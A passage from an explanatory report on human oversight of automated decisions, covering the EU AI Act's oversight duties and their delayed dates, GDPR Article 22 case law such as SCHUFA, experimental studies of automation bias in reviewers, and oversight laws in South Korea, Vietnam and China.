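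A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must maintain technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer might decide that it needs a shutdown capability to mitigate those risks, but Article 14 does not require one for a model as such.

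Article 14 applies once somebody turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, which a developer can do without planning to. SRD Rechtsanwälte report that, under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its instructions, documentation and advertising consistently exclude them. Developers will presumably add terms that forbid customers to use their chatbots for high-risk purposes such as hiring.

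If the supermarket chain ignores that line and has a chatbot rank its applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system, because under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's obligations. The chain would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the chain may have duties it cannot meet, which is perhaps a good reason to buy a tool designed to rank applicants.

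### New dates and the missing guidelines

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Shortly before the 2026 date, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Article 14 and Article 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

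The amendment left the wording of both articles alone. It did change several things around them, and most of these changes narrow their reach.

AI in machinery will no longer fall directly under Article 14. The Commission must have corresponding requirements in effect under the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, so the warehouse robot should still be subject to oversight rules. For other products, the Commission can limit the application of Article 14 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

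The general duty to train staff in AI is also weaker now, because providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. This makes Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers more important.

Systems already on the market may avoid the rules for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers without complying. Since the exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, those customers are apparently exempt from Article 26 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Other systems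 have no final deadline, which gives providers an obvious incentive to leave old designs unchanged.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and the amendment extended this task to the deployer's duties in Article 26. By late November 2026 the Commission had apparently published none of these guidelines. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance is to follow. The drafts came more than three months after their 2 February deadline. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

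### Is the wording too vague?

The Act does not define "effectively", "appropriate" or "proportionate". In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act demands a competent, trained overseer with authority but "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it", or who that person is. The objection about how to meet and enforce the requirement is stronger than the one about who the overseer is, which seems weak because Article 26 deliberately leaves that choice to the deployer and lists the qualities the person needs.

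"Effectively" may mean only that overseers have the information and controls they need, which fits paragraph 4's list of things overseers must be able to do. Or it may mean that oversight reduces harm, which fits the aim in paragraph 2. On the first reading, the software company complies if its tool has clear explanations and a working override. On the second, it would also have to check whether recruiters who use these features catch bad scores, and change the design if they don't.

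The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, including the stop button. A provider could therefore bring back something like Parliament's dropped exception by claiming that a stop function would be disproportionate for its particular product.

The best argument for flexible wording is that one article has to cover a wide range of systems. A rule requiring ten minutes of review per decision would be excessive for some uses and useless for a surgical robot, which needs a response within a second. The two-person rule in paragraph 5 is the most precise part of the article, and it shows the drawback of precision. Inspectors can easily check that two people confirmed a match, but a firm can just as easily have two people confirm matches without looking at them.

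However, no one with authority has yet said what Article 14's flexible wording requires. Forthcoming guidelines will not settle the matter, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it is unlikely to get a case on Article 14 before the duties apply. In the meantime, the provider decides what oversight is appropriate and has a financial interest in keeping it cheap.

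The Commission could use its guidelines to recommend a test, which would probably be a better remedy than a more exact definition. Before selling a CV tool, a provider would give it to working recruiters, plant some scores that it knows to be wrong, and report how many the recruiters corrected. The provider would still choose the design, but "effective" would refer to something an authority could examine. The results would probably overstate how well the oversight works, since recruiters who know they are being tested will check more carefully than they would in routine use months later. If they still missed most of the planted errors, the tool would be hard to defend under Article 14.

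## What right to human intervention does GDPR Article 22 give?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the law allows such a decision, the person can usually have a human reconsider it. Courts have had time to interpret Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, but not yet Article 14 of the AI Act.

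### The rule and its exceptions

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of significant decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. According to *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, software may still decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
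- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards, but they need not include human intervention. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the safeguards "may include" human intervention, but for decisions based on a contract or consent they must include it.

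A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, software may decide alone using such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Either way, suitable safeguards are required.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. A bank outside the three exceptions therefore breaks the law with its first automated refusal, whether or not the customer complains. The wording alone suggests that people have to claim the right, as they might have had to under the 1995 directive.

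### When does a human count?

Article 22 and its three safeguards stop applying if a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

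The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view on 4 April 2023 in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed those decisions. The court found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

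The drivers first wanted information, because the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests, but that the evidence for a fourth driver was insufficient. The Ola drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", earning profile and journey allocation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Across the two companies' cases, the court treated automatic ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions.

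The guidelines and the rulings make it risky to rely on a person who only clicks "confirm", but they set no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement with the software. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be approving its decisions without checking them, or the software may be right that often. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, so a bank would be wise to record what its reviewers looked at, how long they took and what they changed. Even a good record proves only that a review took place, and is weak evidence that the reviewer would have noticed an error.

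### When is a score a decision?

In its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency can be making a decision when it calculates a score, even though it does not lend the money.

TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts how a German bank refused a woman a loan on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data she considered wrong, but it gave her only general information. The Hesse state data protection authority declined to act, so she sued.

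Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the dispute was about whether the credit score was itself a decision; nobody disputed that the score was automatic or that refusing credit was significant enough. The Court relied on the referring court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and almost always refuse a loan when it is too low. On those facts, it held that calculating the score is already an automated decision.

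The Court's main reason was to avoid a gap in legal protection. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally could not give her one because it does not know how the agency calculates the score.

According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee made the final refusal. On a narrow reading of "solely", that employee's involvement would have defeated the claim. The Court treated the score as the decision, so it didn't need to ask how carefully the employee had thought about it. This partly closes the loophole for earlier automated steps that Crootof and her colleagues had criticised a few months before.

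The CJEU did not put a number on "strongly". A bank that refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, but it is hard to say whether one that refuses 60 per cent does. It is also unclear how useful human intervention at the agency would be, since its staff can correct a score but can't grant a loan. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

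### What explanation does the person get?

People can contest a decision properly only if they know the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

The CJEU settled much of this in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates creditworthiness, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), which suggests that the threshold for a "similarly significant" effect is not very high.

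According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, and the company does not have to disclose the algorithm. It might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

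Companies often reply that their scoring method is a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the Court ruled that they must submit the information they consider secret to the data protection authority or a court, which decides whether secrecy outweighs the customer's right.

### One refused loan, from score to review

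Suppose a woman applies online for a €6,000 loan. The bank requests her score from a credit agency, whose software returns 41 out of 100. The bank's software rejects every applicant who scores below 50, and she receives a refusal within seconds.

The bank's refusal and the agency's score probably both count as automated decisions, because no human considered the refusal and the bank drew strongly on the score. She can therefore ask both companies for human intervention.

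The bank now needs an exception, and it will probably argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the bank would have to explain why a less intrusive method, such as having a loan officer read the file, would not have worked. It could instead have asked for her explicit consent before the software decided, but that consent has to be freely given. If no exception applies, the refusal was unlawful, and a later review would not make it lawful.

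Next, she asks why she was turned down. The bank can tell her about its threshold of 50, but only the agency can explain her score of 41. The agency tells her that she would have scored 58 without an unpaid phone bill. Both companies normally have one month to respond, with a possible extension for complicated requests.

The bill turns out to belong to the previous tenant of her flat. She asks the bank for human intervention and sends a letter from the phone company that confirms this. A loan officer who enters her details again and gets another score of 41 has merely repeated the automated decision. He has to read the letter, look at her income and be able to approve the loan even if the score stays at 41.

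The reviewer may still refuse the loan, perhaps because the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. Article 22 gives her a right to have a person consider her case, not a right to the loan. If she thinks the review was a formality, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. She should also ask the credit agency to correct its records, or other lenders will see the same wrong score.

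### The Commission's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. This proposal is separate from the amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act. The new article would state when organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that human intervention could become a formality.

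This objection seems somewhat overstated as a point about the rule's structure, because "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" cover the same three situations. However, courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a permission more generously.

EDRi's other, stronger objection is that the proposal would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The bank in the example would no longer have to explain why a loan officer couldn't have read the file, so nearly every lender could use the contract exception. Customers would still have the right to human intervention after the decision.

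The member states, which negotiate through the Council, pulled back from part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble kept the looser test of necessity, adding that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated solutions. That condition only compares automated solutions with each other, so it would not help a customer who wants a loan officer instead.

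The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The main changes reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* are about matters such as cookies, research and data breaches, not Article 22. The member states therefore seem unlikely to insist on abandoning the prohibition, but the looser test of necessity could still become law. Negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The present Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a text.

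### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. For most automated decisions, organisations no longer need to meet one of the three exceptions, though they still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. A general prohibition remains only for significant decisions based on sensitive data.

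The bank in the example could therefore reject applicants automatically in Britain without showing that automation was necessary or asking for their consent. An applicant who wanted a review would have much the same rights as in the EU. The difference matters most to people who never ask for a review, because only a prohibition protects them.

British law is clearer about token reviewers. It defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. A clerk who almost always follows a credit score would struggle to meet that test. However, ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could loosen the definition without a new act.

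### How this differs from the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies before a provider sells a system, while the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply after software has made a decision about a person. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

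| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The organisation that decides, or calculates a decisive score | The provider | The deployer |
| When it matters | When software decides about a person, and afterwards | Before sale | After a decision |
| Decisions a human really makes with software | Not covered | Covered, if the system is high-risk | Covered, with a few exceptions |
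| What the affected person can demand | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Nothing | An explanation |

In the CV-screening example, the supermarket chain may have done nothing wrong under the AI Act when no recruiter read the CV of the woman whose career break the tool had misread. Under the GDPR, though, her rejection looks like a solely automated decision, because the recruiters who read other applicants' CVs played no part in it. The chain would need an exception, and if it relied on a contract or consent, she could insist that a recruiter read her CV. If every applicant whose CV went unread did the same, the chain would lose all the time the software had saved, so it depends on most of them not asking.

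## Do human overseers catch errors?

Overseers catch some errors, but in experiments they also accept many wrong outputs and reject many correct ones. The oversight rules in the GDPR and the AI Act are based on the assumption that a person who checks a system's results will tend to improve them. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting the errors they correct.

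### Two ways to fail

Automation bias, which Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of, produces two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. A loan officer who rejects a good customer because of a wrongly low score makes an error of commission, while a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software marked the scan as clear makes an error of omission.

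Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

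The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice from software. It is easy to overlook because someone who often overrules the software looks conscientious. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and some of them could consult a large language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it apparently did not use most of its good advice.

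### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the uses that the AI Act regulates. The team, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

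A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. They did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

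Nevertheless, the generic AI changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias in favour of Germans, because the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but both seem to be involved, because the discriminatory AI shifted the professionals' choices even though they mostly ignored it.

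The study's design limits how far its findings apply to oversight in general. The professionals saw only the few characteristics the software used, so they had no extra information to correct it with, whereas a real recruiter can telephone the applicant. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. The Joint Research Centre (2025) hopes the findings will inform standards and guidelines for the AI Act.

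### When the software is better than the reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two alone.

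The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone, and this difference matters more for the law than the average. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. With the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and the combination reached 69%, less than the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

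Over 95% of the systems studied gave the human the final decision, as oversight laws typically provide. Organisations usually buy software because it does a task better than their staff, so adding a human reviewer is likely to reduce accuracy. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, which has probably made this more common.

However, not every law aims to improve average accuracy. A reviewer who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if she stops the rare error that would kill a patient, and the meta-analysis does not measure whether reviewers stop such errors. Its results also vary greatly between experiments.

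### Reviewing what a language model wrote

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task similar to everyday office review. The workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, with a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted errors modelled on ones that language models had made.

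The workers caught 82% of errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. They needed similar knowledge to recognise that the AI's figure in another table was correct, and only 21% of them accepted it.

Workers who had to correct any figure they rejected reported fewer errors, presumably because rejecting a figure meant more work. This matters for employers who require staff to justify departing from a score but not agreeing with it.

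Doctors are also vulnerable to errors in AI output, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

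### Green's critique

The most influential case against oversight requirements is Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

Green first argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Many places already give people discretion over algorithmic recommendations, and people often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that require "meaningful"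 human input expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and not rely on it too much, but explanations often increase misplaced trust, and automation bias persists after training.

Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight make things worse because they permit agencies to use tools that nobody should trust. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because it found he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

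The reviewer also takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did a poor job, but they had not chosen to use the system.

Green's first argument fits the experiments quite well, although people sometimes catch errors. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by their screening tool. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine gives further examples, including child welfare experts in Britain, drivers who took over from autonomous cars and the many ChatGPT users who notice its factual mistakes.

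Green's second argument has weaker support, since he illustrates it with cases but doesn't estimate how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they could not have promised human review. Some agencies might have used the tool without any review. His argument about blame doesn't depend on overseers failing, since he thinks agency leaders and vendors would escape responsibility even if review worked.

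Green defines human oversight as judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His critique therefore applies to the overseer's power to override outputs under Article 14, but barely to the power to stop a system or the deployer's duty to suspend one that looks dangerous. Someone who is poor at spotting individual wrong scores may still notice that the system passes hardly anyone over 55.

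### Do training, time, authority and design help?

Defenders of oversight can reply that most reviewers work under bad conditions and would do better under good ones. Green himself calls this an open empirical question, and researchers have tested some conditions much more than others.

Physicians in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to AI errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Experience seems to help, as it did in the mammogram study. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, the more advanced residents were much less susceptible. But these studies compare people at different career stages, and an employer can't provide years of practice in a course on AI. Johannes Walter told Andrews that there was little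 literature on how to improve judges' handling of AI advice.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military which found that people skip independent checks more often under cognitive load. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who spent longer on the task were somewhat more accurate after adjusting for other factors, but they also rejected correct figures more often. The experiment did not assign review times, so the more careful workers may just have taken longer.

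**Authority** is the condition that laws mention most and these experiments measure least. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's study had complete authority over their choices, as American judges do, but this did not prevent discrimination. Authority is therefore clearly not sufficient, though it is presumably necessary.

The evidence is best for interface design, and it is partly encouraging. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the accuracy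 of the other models' ratings, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make physicians more likely to accept it.

Explaining an AI's answers is a popular way to help overseers catch errors, but it has a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly improved the results of human-AI combinations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Explanations do seem to help when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task.

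A more promising method is to have reviewers record their own decisions before they see the software's. This has reduced over-reliance in experiments, but reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, so the organisation loses much of the time the software was meant to save.

### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each case and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 120 and miss 80. The reviews take about 83 hours a day, so the agency needs about 12 people who each review for seven hours.

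These figures are invented, but varying them shows what the result depends on. The last two rows below use the average of 55 seconds per item and the highest and lowest catch rates from Beck and colleagues.

| Review | Staff hours a day | Errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 30 seconds, catching 60% | 83 | 120 | 80 |
| The same, but also overturning 1% of correct decisions | 83 | 120 | 178 |
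| 55 seconds, catching 82% | 153 | 164 | 36 |
| 55 seconds, catching 31% | 153 | 62 | 138 |

The third row is the most worrying because there are 9,800 correct decisions. If reviewers overturn 1% of them, they create 98 new errors and cancel most of the benefit. If they overturn a little over 1.2%, review creates more errors than it corrects. An agency that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would miss these new errors.

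Catching each error in the basic case takes about 42 minutes of staff time. That time is well spent if the error would have stopped a family's benefits, but probably wasted if it would have sent a parcel to the wrong depot. Improving the software until it gets only 0.8% of cases wrong would also leave 80 errors, without any reviewers.

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic for this job. In the experiments, 30% to 57% of the suggestions in the measured cases were wrong, but these reviewers would see one error in 50 cases, or one every 25 minutes. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time and would have little reason to stay alert.

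The agency could use the same 83 hours to review only the 2,000 most doubtful cases for two and a half minutes each. If those cases contained 150 of the 200 errors, the reviewers would have to catch more than 80% of them to improve on the original plan, and nobody would review the cases containing the other 50. The missed errors would probably fall unevenly across applicants. If the software misreads career breaks and the reviewers don't recognise the problem, the errors will keep affecting applicants who have taken them.

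### When a duty of oversight is likely to help

When oversight is meant to prevent harm rather than protect dignity, reviewers are most likely to help if they know something the software doesn't. For example, a loan officer who reads a phone company's letter about an unpaid bill can correct a score that the software couldn't. A recruiter who gets the same CV as the software and has half a minute to disagree with it probably can't catch its errors. A right to be heard could therefore prevent more harm than a requirement that someone look at every output, because it brings in new information.

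Errors also have to be easier to spot than the original task is to perform, and reviewers need few enough cases to check them properly. A provider can make errors easier to spot by showing the evidence next to the output, and a deployer can reduce each reviewer's caseload by hiring more people or automating less. If neither is possible, it may be better to improve the software or not use it.

Finally, someone has to measure whether the reviewers help, including how many correct outputs they wrongly override. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief on the AI Act that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in that particular case. Green would go further for governments and bar an agency from adopting an algorithm until it had published such evidence and the public had reviewed and approved its use.

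## Which laws outside the EU require human oversight?

South Korea, Vietnam, China and several American states have laws that require human involvement in the use of AI systems, and they differ mainly in when a person must be involved. Some give companies a general duty to supervise a system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does. Others let people appeal to a human after software has helped decide something about them. The strictest require a human to make or confirm a decision before it takes effect, but they cover only a few kinds of decision, such as firing an employee or refusing to pay for medical treatment. Frontier-model statutes such as California's SB 53 mostly regulate developers and don't cover these decisions.

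### A duty to supervise: South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, police biometrics, and decisions about jobs and loans, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Many of these areas are also on the EU's high-risk lists.

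South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to explain its results, protect users, keep records and ensure "human management and supervision", according to a Future of Privacy Forum (2025) table comparing the act with the EU's. The law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), describes the last duty as a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's act, the Korean act does not list what overseers must be able to do. It leaves such detail to guidance. A government agency published some of this guidance on the day the act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

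The bigger difference is who has to supervise the AI. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the act binds developers that provide AI and "deployers" that offer products or services using somebody else's AI. The EU defines "deployer" more broadly. A supermarket chain in Seoul that buys a CV-screening tool for its own vacancies doesn't offer AI to anyone, so it appears to be an ordinary user under the Korean act. The vendor would have to ensure supervision, but the chain would have no duty like that in the EU's Article 26 to appoint competent recruiters and give them authority to depart from the tool's scores. A rejected applicant might get more protection from South Korea's data protection law, which since March 2024 has let people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or demand an explanation.

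The Korean act does not ban any uses of AI outright, but the science ministry can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service, according to *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour (VietnamPlus, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Its safeguards for high-risk systems draw on those of the EU and South Korea. The law firm Rajah & Tann considers many of the law's concepts "lifted" from the EU's AI Act (*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*).

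The general principle in Vietnam's AI law is broader than anything in the EU's act. Article 4 calls for maintaining "human control and the ability to intervene in all decisions", as quoted in *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Read literally, this would require someone to be able to intervene in every message that a spam filter deletes, which nobody can have intended. The principle probably works as a guide to interpreting the law's more specific duties, many of which still need further rules. Singapore has relied on guidance instead, including for AI agents.

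### China: users, censors and crisis staff

China has no general AI law comparable to the EU's, so its requirements are spread over rules for particular services and kinds of data. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse to let software make such a decision alone. But the article omits the GDPR's express right to human intervention and the safeguards that go with it. A person who refuses an automated decision presumably gets a human one, but the article sets no standard for its quality.

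Chinese law also requires human intervention to promote content the state prefers, a purpose that has no equivalent in the EU rules. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to have mechanisms for manual intervention in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of trending searches, so that these show content in line with "mainstream" values. The same regulations separately protect readers by requiring platforms to let them switch off personalised recommendations.

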